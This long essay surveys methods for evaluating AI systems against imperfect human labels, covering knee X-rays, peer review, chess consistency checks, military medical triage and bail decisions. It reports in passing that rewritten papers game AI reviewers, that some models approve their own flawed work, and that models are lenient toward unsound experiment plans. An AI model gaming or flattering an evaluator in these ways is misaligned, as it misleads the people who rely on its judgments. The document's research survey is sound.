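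Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. The study treated grade 0 as healthy, grade 1 as uncertain, and grades 2 and above as arthritic. Using the original labels from a public repository, the researchers picked images of 25 healthy knees, 25 arthritic ones and no grade 1s. They asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same images without seeing the labels. After discussion, this panel put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1. It also moved five from healthy to arthritic and none from arthritic to healthy.

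| Answer key | Images scored | Students alone | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

With the panel's key, the gain from the assistant is half the size of the gain in the repository result and no longer statistically significant. A reader who saw only the repository result would conclude that the assistant clearly helped.

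The data don't support the obvious explanation that the assistant, which had learned from the repository's labels, passed the repository's mistakes on to the students. The assistant agreed with the repository on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with it, compared with 82% of the other 22.

The gain shrank mainly because the two analyses scored different images. Even with the repository's labels, the gain on the 27 clear images was not significant. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify, where seeing the AI's answer moved 116 of the students' decisions toward the repository's label and 26 away from it. No one can tell whether the students improved on these images without knowing whether the knees were arthritic. Counting all 23 as healthy made the benefit almost disappear, and counting them all as arthritic left a small benefit that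 was not significant.

The panel's key isn't clearly better than the repository's. Before discussion, the three readers had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on the yes/no question. They also graded somewhat higher on average than the repository, so they may just have been stricter. Because 21 of the 27 clear images showed arthritis, a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, almost as much as the students scored working alone. Two secondary tests did find a small benefit on the panel's key. In one, the assistant's answer corrected 61 decisions and spoiled 40. The assistant probably helped a little, but the study can't establish the five-point gain.

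The choice of answer key affected another finding. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but with the panel's labels the association was no longer significant and pointed slightly the other way. Baltay and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about personality.

### How a copy can beat the original

A system that learns from human decisions can become more accurate than the people who made them. Suppose a loan officer uses a rule that is right on 90% of applications, but does the opposite on a random tenth of them because of tiredness or distraction. The officer is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A system that recovers the rule from the officer's decisions will be right 90% of the time, because it copies the rule without the lapses. If the system is scored by how often it matches the officer, it also gets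 90%, but it is right in nine of every ten cases marked as errors.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg then compared both the ratings and the weighted formulas' outputs with the diagnoses.

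The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. The improvement was small, but 86% of the formulas did better than the psychologists they were based on. Most still did when Goldberg built them using data from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

Goldberg's mathematics explains the gain. The formula's accuracy is the product of two numbers: how closely the psychologist's weights resemble the best possible weights (0.68 on average) and how well the best weights predict the diagnosis (0.46). The psychologist's accuracy is that product multiplied by how closely the psychologist sticks to the formula (0.77), plus a small amount for noticing patterns that a weighted sum misses.

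formula: 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31

psychologist: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The second figure is slightly higher than the measured 0.28 because it multiplies averages over 29 people. The formula scores higher than the psychologist whenever the loss from inconsistency is greater than the bonus. This was usually the case, but in one of the seven groups of patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical formula 0.13.

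Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula built from the averaged ratings got only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random lapses. Neither method removes errors the judges share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model will keep it. In the loan example, a system would drop the errors the officer made when tired but keep any prejudice that was part of the rule.

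Inconsistency may not be the whole explanation. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that formulas with random weights also beat real judges. Random weights don't preserve anyone's judgment, so this result suggests that weighted sums are good predictors when each factor counts in the right direction. In a university admissions example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a formula giving equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of an applicant's previous college correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments.

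A model can also predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices do, which is different from being more accurate than people. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, had 58 people choose between gambles and safer options, then gave them some of the same problems again one or two weeks later. The share of people who chose each gamble had a correlation of 0.78 or 0.67 with the share on the repeat. Published models' predictions had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with other groups' choices. Sifar and Srivastava treat the models' higher correlations as a warning sign and suspect that some models overfit the test data.

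Part of the gap is harmless, however, because both rounds of human choices contain random variation, while a model of people's average tendencies adds none of its own. If two rounds have a correlation of 0.78, a perfect model of those tendencies would reach about 0.88, the square root of 0.78. Any correlation above that must have another cause, which could be overfitting or just larger groups of people.

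### Looking again at the disagreements

To learn whether a system is better than its labelers, evaluators can ask experts to recheck the cases where the system and the labelers disagree. Philippov, Salman and colleagues did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) for a benchmark that tests identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. AI models flagged suspicious answers, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently, with two votes out of three deciding each case. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions as unanswerable. On the corrected answer key, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three model families were statistically tied.

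Philippov and colleagues also had leading models relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it without changing anything else. The systems scored several points higher on test sets that the models hadn't relabeled. This is hard to explain unless the models' labels were better overall than the human ones they replaced.

Rechecking matters most for tests that researchers build from AI failures. When a benchmark becomes too easy, they often keep only the examples that current systems get wrong, which can raise the share of mislabeled examples. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. According to a later relabeling, 11.1% of the labels on its 50,000 validation images were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% were wrong. Only 11% of the missed images were correctly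 labeled pictures of one object, which is what a hard test needs.

Label errors can affect a leaderboard less than their frequency suggests. In one benchmark, about a third of the ImageNet pictures had no correct label, but scoring against corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved none of the top ten models more than two places. The corrections are also uncertain, since two human relabelings of ImageNet disagreed on whether the original label was right for 14% of images.

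Rechecking disagreements has a serious weakness because it can't find errors the AI and the record share. The 88% system disagrees with the record on only five cases in 100. Experts who recheck those five will find the system right on four. If they correct the key and rescore the system, it gets 99%, because the 11 shared errors still count as correct. For the 95% system, the same procedure gives 95.75%, very close to its true accuracy. Evaluators therefore also need to recheck a random sample of agreements.

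A second AI system can help find suspicious agreements, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates label errors from images on which two models agree, and deliberately uses two models with uncorrelated errors. Such pairs may be getting harder to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models share more errors, as do models from the same developer.

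### Certifying a system with imperfect labels

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to show that an AI is more accurate than its labelers without knowing any of the correct answers. The method calculates the highest accuracy the labelers could have and the lowest accuracy the AI could have, then checks whether the AI's is higher.

How often labelers agree with one another puts an upper limit on their accuracy. If two labelers are each right with probability h, independently, both are right h² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so h can be no higher than the square root of their agreement rate. For example, if labelers agree on 81% of cases, their average accuracy is at most 90%. This limit holds as long as one labeler is at least as likely to be right when another is right, which is plausible if some cases are easier than others.

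Xu and colleagues prove that an AI's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the labelers' combined answers. The proof assumes that when the combined answer is wrong, the AI is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. On a yes/no task, that means the AI must be right on at least half of the questions where the combined answer is wrong.

They checked both assumptions on two artificial tasks, in which ten people judged the most common color or shape in a picture and the correct answer was known. The assumptions held, although the weaker of two models got only 58% of the missed shapes right. They then applied the method to published results. On a benchmark of 10,000 sentence pairs that tests whether one sentence follows from the other, the five labelers per pair could be at most 90.4% accurate on average. A 2020 model matched 91.9% of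 the combined labels, enough to certify it as better than the average labeler with more than 99.9% confidence.

That confidence accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the assumption about the AI is wrong. Nobody could check the assumption on the real benchmark because it has no independent set of correct answers. The assumption is also less likely to hold there, because language models usually learn from labels of the same kind as the test labels and can pick up the labelers' habits, while the models in the artificial tasks apparently learned from computer-generated answers.

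The assumption fails for the 88% system, which is right on only 4 of the 15 cases the record gets wrong, so the method would put its accuracy at 95% or more. A worse system might be right on 83 of the 85 cases the record gets right and only one of the other 15. It would score 97% with a true accuracy of 84%. If the labelers' limit were 90%, this system would pass by seven points, even though it is right less often than the record.

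The method can also fail to recognize an AI that is better than the labelers. The perfect system scores 85%, which is below the labelers' limit of 90%, so the method doesn't certify it. Adding labelers would help because it usually improves their combined answer, but not if they share a mistake. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' accuracy doesn't detect shared mistakes either. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers where possible to check the assumptions. For a yes/no task, that set should include enough of the labelers' errors to show how often the AI repeats them.

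### Checking whether answers fit together

We can sometimes tell that a system's answers to two questions can't both be right, even when nobody knows the right answer to either. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method: find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the system's answers are related in that way. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

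Chess is a good test because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect who should win, so the rating should stay the same. On 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chances at 68%, but its estimate fell to zero after the move it had recommended, which a weak player could recognize as a mistake.

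Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, for bail decisions on 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the same defendant's criminal record was made worse. Judges might disagree about any one of those defendants, but it is hard to defend both of the model's decisions.

Passing such checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several, including the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared AI forecasters' consistency with their accuracy once the events had happened. On questions from prediction markets, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Violations of the 100% rule had a correlation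 of 0.60 with error on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

*Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reports that consistency closely tracks accuracy in models that answer questions about images, but warns that a biased model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), newer models were more consistent on a high-school statistics test, as one would expect if they had simply become better at statistics.

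*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often ten models approved their own work when asked to judge it, for example by confirming that an example they had produced really was one. The models that did so more often also repeated more mistakes from a set of physician-verified medical errors, even after accounting for medical knowledge. This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, because the comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, greater consistency on a topic didn't predict more mistakes on it. Some models may just be inclined to say yes. Still, an evaluator who chose the most self-consistent of these ten models would probably have picked one of the more error-prone ones.

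A stable misconception can pass every consistency check. For example, a lending system could wrongly treat everyone in one trade as a bad risk, yet give the same answer however the application is worded and rate a larger debt as worse than a smaller one. A model may also have learned what evaluators look for. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies tests from economists' surveys to language models, notes that models may have been trained on the literature behind the tests.

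### Answers a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This works even if the author is far better at mathematics than any human reviewer, because the program only applies fixed rules. No human answer serves as the key, so human errors can't lower the score of a correct proof.

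But the program can't check whether the theorem is the one people meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the program will accept a valid proof of nonsense. A person still has to read the statement, although it is usually much shorter than the proof. The check also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, and a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

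Running a program is a less complete check. It shows what the program does on the inputs tested, but the evaluator still has to know what the program should have done. The database benchmark had this problem. A computer can run an agent's query and compare its result with a reference query's, but people wrote the reference queries, and some were wrong.

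## What to do when qualified people disagree

Suppose five loan officers read the same application, and three approve it while two deny it. The two may have misread the applicant's income, or they may not have heard about a phone call in which the applicant mentioned a new job. Or all five may know the same facts but disagree about how much risk the bank should take on a first-time buyer. The recorded vote is three to two in each case, but the right way to score an AI system depends on why the officers disagreed.

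### Slips, missing information and differences of judgment

An evaluator can often find the cause of a disagreement by asking again. Slips mostly disappear when the officers reread the file a week later, since few people misread the same figure twice. Disagreements caused by missing information disappear once everyone has the same facts. Any disagreement that remains is probably a difference of judgment. The researchers who labeled proposals for TASTE had disagreements of all three kinds.

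Sometimes nobody has the information needed to settle a disagreement. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why diagnosis is uncertain, including incomplete scientific knowledge of some diseases and a lack of time or money for more tests. Two doctors who have to guess may guess differently without either making a mistake.

A majority vote works well against careless mistakes. If each of five officers independently misreads one file in ten, the majority is right 99% of the time. Voting is less reliable when most of the officers lack relevant information, because four officers who never heard about the phone call will outvote the one who took it.

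Voting hides differences of judgment altogether. Say 60% of the bank's officers put the bank's risk first and 40% put the borrower's hardship first. With enough voters, the majority vote matches the first group's judgment on every file where the two groups differ. A system that shared the minority's view would then be marked wrong on all of those files, because the answer key records only the majority's judgment.

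### Scoring against the whole split

The alternative is to keep all the answers and score a system on how well it predicts the split. Suppose 60 of 100 officers approve an application, and three systems each estimate the share who would approve.

| System's estimate | Scored against "approve" | Distance from the split | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| 60% | Right | 0 | 0.67 |
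| 45% | Wrong | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The distance is half the sum of the gaps between the system's shares and the officers' shares. For the 99% system that is (|0.99 − 0.60| + |0.01 − 0.40|) / 2 = 0.39. Log loss checks the system against each officer in turn and charges it the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that officer's answer. With an estimate of q, the average charge is

log loss = −(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q))

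Even a perfect estimate has a loss of 0.67, because nobody can predict what each officer will say. Both measures rank the 45% system well above the 99% system, although only the 99% system matches the majority.

A system that must answer "approve" or "deny" can agree with officers more often than they agree with each other, just by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of officers would approve an application, a system that always approves such applications matches a randomly chosen officer 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen officers match each other only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The system's higher agreement rate is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

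Scoring an AI system on how closely it predicts the split among qualified people is also wrong in some cases. Suppose 60 of 100 officers approve a file and 40 reject it. If the 40 misread the applicant's income, a system that predicts a 60% chance of approval would get full marks for predicting their mistakes. The split could also mean either that the same 60 officers always approve such files or that each of the 100 approves them about 60% of the time. The evaluator can only tell by asking the same officers more than once.

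### How many raters each item needs

A small panel gives a poor estimate of how qualified people are divided. If 60% of all officers would approve an application, the majority will reject it in 32% of random panels of five and 25% of random panels of eleven.

Most AI benchmarks use one to five raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes work at Google Research on whether that is enough. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of subjective material, such as 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked which combinations reliably detected a real difference between two models.

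One, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. Whether it was better to add items or raters depended on the score. Adding items helped more for matching the majority answer, while capturing the range of opinion required more raters. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters, perhaps as 50 items with 20 raters each instead of 1,000 items with one. Even a larger number of ratings could give unreliable results if they were divided poorly.

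### Reporting clear and disputed cases separately

Elangovan and colleagues propose a remedy for medical tests that use the majority label as the answer key. They start from a simple model. If a share *p* of doctors gives the majority answer on each case, another similar doctor should score *p* on average. On disputed cases with p = 0.6, a doctor who answers 100 questions has about one chance in 60,000 of getting at least 80 right. On clear cases with p = 0.9, the chance is 99%. Coin flipping averages 50% on both sets, so the doctor's expected lead is only 10 points on the disputed cases, compared with 40 on the clear ones. A test made up mostly of disputed cases can therefore make a poor system look nearly as good as a doctor.

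They therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. They tried this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labeled each of 500 test images, and three others provided a human baseline. Those three were 95% accurate when all five agreed, but 63% when the five split three to two.

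The comparison with AI models changed too. For enlarged hearts, Google's Gemini 3 had an overall F1 score of 0.66, and the radiologists had 0.68. F1 combines the share of real findings caught with the share of reported findings that were real. On the unanimous images, Gemini scored 0.35 lower than the radiologists. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' score fell from 0.98 on unanimous images to 0.72 on the most disputed ones, where the models appeared to beat them with scores of about 0.76.

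A second test, on about 200,000 German mammograms, adds less. Every available label had been used to make the answer key, so Elangovan and colleagues scored one of those labels, chosen at random, against the key. When two doctors disagree and a third decides, two of the three labels always match the key, so the 67% accuracy reported for disputed cases only reflects how the key was made.

Reporting results separately for clear and disputed cases keeps the disputed cases in the evaluation, whereas a filter like TASTE's removes them. But if all five radiologists made the same mistake on a case, that case would still count as clear.

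### Two committees, one pile of papers

Peer review is the best-measured example of qualified people disagreeing. At a large machine learning conference, several reviewers score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair uses their reviews to recommend acceptance or rejection. The NeurIPS conference has twice sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives error ranges of 19% to 33% for 2014 and 20% to 26% for 2021, so the drop may be due to chance.

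In 2021, two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because committees reject most papers. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with only 99 in common, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same numbers at random would have disagreed on 35% of papers instead of 23%, which gives a kappa of about 0.34.

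Individual reviewers agree even less. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often independent reviewers put two papers in the same order, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They compared the scores from one reviewer slot, such as Reviewer 1, with those from another, and repeated this for 1,000 random choices of slots. On average, the reviewers agreed on the order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

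That figure sets a ceiling for any AI system scored against individual reviewers. At 61% agreement, the formula for two independent raters, (1 + edge × edge) / 2, gives an edge of √0.22 ≈ 0.47. A system that always picked the order most reviewers prefer would match a single reviewer at most (1 + 0.47) / 2 ≈ 73% of the time. A higher score would suggest a leak or a mistake in the test. The ceiling holds whether reviewers make mistakes or have different tastes, because it depends only on how often they agree.

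Huang reports an estimate from the 2014 experiment that about half the variation in scores was subjective. Discussion among reviewers brings their scores closer, but closer scores don't necessarily mean better decisions. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. When they simulated the score changes that follow discussion without adding any new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more but the list of accepted papers got worse.

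They also found that growth can make decisions more arbitrary even if reviewers disagree no more than before. Between 2023 and 2027, the number of papers reviewed at ICLR grew eightfold, and more of them clustered near the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. In their simulations, the chance that the process rejected a paper belonging in the top tenth rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027.

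### Scoring reviewers against decisions they helped make

In *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), a panel of AI reviewers with different assigned personalities judged 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. Another AI agent weighed their reviews and recommended accepting or rejecting each paper. Its recommendations matched the conference's decisions on 81.8% of papers, slightly below the 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

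But the human reviewers had helped make the decisions. Huang found that a simple formula based on reviewers' scores separates accepted from rejected ICLR papers with an AUC of 0.933, so the scores largely determine the outcome. If three reviewers each flipped a coin and an area chair followed the majority, each reviewer would match the decision 75% of the time, because the other two would both land on the opposite side only one time in four. An AI flipping its own coin would match it 50% of the time. The reviewers' 83.9% is inflated in this way by an unknown amount, and the AI might predict a fresh committee's decision better than a single reviewer would.

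The sample also probably had fewer borderline papers than the real conference, because Sahu and colleagues included all 593 papers that ICLR had chosen for talks or "spotlights" but only 300 of the 3,115 ordinary acceptances. The 81.8% figure was the best result from several ways of combining the AI reviews, and the others scored between 61% and 75%.

A fairer test excludes the reviewer being scored from the reference. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did this for ICLR 2027 submissions by setting aside one human reviewer per paper and using the average of the other two as the reference. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's ranking correlated with that reference at 0.44, compared with 0.23 for the set-aside reviewers' ranking. The margin of error put the difference between just below zero and 0.42. Two OpenAI models also did better than single reviewers on another 119 papers, with similar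 uncertainty.

As with the loan officers, this suggests that Opus 5.5 predicts the typical reviewer's judgment better than another reviewer does, not that it judges papers better.

An AI can also rank papers reasonably well without being able to identify the acceptance cutoff. On decided papers from ICLR 2026, the two OpenAI models' ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51), but their percentile placements did better (0.66 and 0.72).

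### The dispute over AI reviewers

Supporters of AI review argue that it could make peer review less random. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with AI reviewers and concluded that they can reduce this randomness. Some evidence also suggests that AI systems and human committees choose similar papers. In *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a system that ranked papers by comparing them in pairs accepted 41.0% of the papers that humans had accepted at ICLR 2024. At NeurIPS 2021, one human committee accepted 48.0% of the papers that another had accepted.

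Consistent verdicts can still be bad. Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their system to predict a paper's citations a year after publication instead of reviewers' scores, though they accept that citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems shouldn't write reviews at all. One reason is that the systems agree with each other too much. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also used similar language and asked the same stock questions about unrelated papers. If three AI reviewers make the same mistake, the second and third can't correct the first.

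Two reviewers who spot the same real flaw will also write similar reviews, though, so similarity doesn't prove shared mistakes. Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better (AUC 0.822) than scores from AI-written reviews did (AUC 0.710). Both kinds of review informed those decisions, but only 21% of all reviews were AI-written, so the human average probably drew on more reviews per paper and had more influence on the decision.

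Their other main objection is that authors can easily game AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the science was the same. This is a serious weakness if authors can freely repeat the rewriting until the score is high enough.

But people may respond to rewriting too. Zhao and colleagues' system also revises a paper's presentation without changing its results, and human experts preferred its versions to the originals 79% of the time. Clearer writing is a merit, so a rewritten paper may deserve a somewhat higher score. To separate deserved increases from undeserved ones, an evaluator would need to show the same rewritten papers to AI and human reviewers and check whether the AI scores rise more.

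### Planting errors with known answers

An evaluator can avoid relying on reviewers' opinions by putting errors into a paper and checking which reviewers find them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages adding up to more than 100, and some reversed the conclusion of a cited paper. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, and the team kept a clean copy of every paper to count false alarms. Twelve AI reviewing systems read the papers, and a panel of three AI models decided which errors each review had caught.

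The best system in each field caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. With a one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11.9% in astrophysics. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Looking things up helped with some errors. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 26.7% of them.

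Two small models built for reviewing, one of them trained on about 79,000 human reviews, caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. The small size of the model trained on reviews may explain much of its failure, but the result suggests that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes. A test that scored only resemblance to human reviews could miss this.

No human reviewers took the test, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors. It also covers only definite errors. A reviewer who finds every sign error may still judge a paper's importance poorly, and importance is where differences of judgment matter most.

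Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to measure how well AI models judge whether a proposed experiment is a sound test of its hypothesis. The benchmark contains 1,099 proposals drawn from 35,209 ICLR submissions. They kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed on soundness and left out those with middling scores, then removed the results and asked twelve AI models to judge the plans. The models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74.0% of those rated unsound.

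When Ho and colleagues told the models to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, approval rates fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt didn't make the models better, on average, at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

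The reviewers who assigned these labels had seen each paper's results, but the models had not. To check whether this mattered, twelve researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The models were probably too lenient, though by how much depends on whose labels are right.

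### Choosing whose judgment to match

A military medic may have to choose between treating a wounded attacker and the attacker's victim. Experienced medics choose differently, so an evaluator can't plant a choice that is clearly wrong. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced In the Moment, a program for such decisions run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA took the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so evaluators accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range of the experts' outlines.

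That approach works less well for choices between patients. Suppose 60% of medics always treat the victim first and 40% always treat the attacker first. An algorithm that chose at random in those proportions would fit the range of human answers perfectly, but no medic in the group behaves that way. In the Moment therefore measures the traits behind people's decisions and tries to match an AI to a particular person or group.

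*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how such a test can work. Each scenario offers several actions, each labeled as reflecting a high or low level of a trait such as risk aversion. The correct answer depends on which person the AI is supposed to match. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the contractor's version, in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each trait and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target person's profile.

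*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff. Participants answered test scenarios, then saw decisions by AI systems that matched their profile to different degrees. The traits in the profile included how much a person favors patients from their own unit and how much weight they give to a patient's responsibility for the situation. When choosing between a matched and an unmatched AI to delegate to, participants picked the matched one 85% of the time. The program's target for its second phase was also 85%, up from 60%.

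Closer matches earned higher trust ratings, but this link was weaker, with a correlation of 0.22 or 0.23, so the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust. British and American researchers ran further trials in October 2025, in which participants learned only afterward that the "medic" they were judging was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defense laboratory, describes the trials but gives no results.

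The program measures whether medics will hand over decisions, not whether the decisions are good. A medic who puts their own unit first would get an AI that does the same and would probably be willing to delegate to it, but a wounded soldier from another unit would have reason to object.

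## When past decisions hide the outcomes

Loan officers' mistakes can still affect an evaluation that scores an AI system against repayment instead of against the officers' decisions. The officers decided who got a loan, and an evaluator can observe repayment only for those people.

Courts have the same problem. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so if an AI system would have released that person, there is no record of how the release would have gone. Biopsies have a milder version of the problem, because doctors perform them mostly on patients they already suspect of having cancer.

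### The missing number

Let R be 1 if the judge released a defendant and 0 if not. Let Y* be 1 if the defendant would miss court when released, and 0 otherwise. Every defendant has a Y*, including those in jail, but the court's file contains only R and

Y = R × Y*

Apart from the choice of letters, this is how Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, define the selective labels problem. When R is 0, Y is 0 whatever Y* is. The share of all defendants who would miss court if released is

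P(Y* = 1) = P(R = 1) × P(Y* = 1 | R = 1) + P(R = 0) × P(Y* = 1 | R = 0)

where the upright bar means "among those with". The file gives the share released, the share jailed and the failure rate among those released. It has no information about the last term, the failure rate among people in jail.

One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to find released defendants whose files look the same as a jailed defendant's and assume that both would behave alike. This fails if the judge saw something that isn't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but in court 20 of them make it fairly clear that they don't plan to come back. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. An evaluator who applies the same 10% rate to the 20 in jail would expect 2 of them to miss court if released. If their real rate is 50%, 10 of them would. The evaluator would therefore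 predict that 10 defendants would miss court if an algorithm released all 100, but 18 would.

Some evaluations avoid the problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates tasks in which a decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it doesn't. For example, a meal's nutritional content is the same whatever anyone decides about it. In medicine, a decision can change an outcome as well as hide it. If a doctor enrolls a patient in a treatment program, the program may make the patient healthier.

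### Making a lenient judge stricter

Judges differ in how many people they release, and some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these two facts in a method called *contraction*.

Suppose two judges each get 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. An algorithm trained on other cases ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the evaluator counts how many would have missed court if the 10 riskiest had stayed in jail. Say 7 of those 10 missed court.

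| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, with the algorithm jailing 10 more | 80 | 11 |

The last two rows have the same number of people in jail, but the algorithm leaves 11 failures and the strict judge 14. The lenient judge had released all 90 people in the calculation, so every outcome is known. Ten people picked at random from the 90 would have included only two who missed court, on average.

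The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- **The judges' defendants are alike.** If the lenient judge works a shift with mostly minor charges, the 11 failures may reflect easier cases.
- **The judge doesn't affect behavior after release.** If the lenient judge's court sends defendants text reminders and the strict judge's doesn't, some of the difference comes from the reminders.
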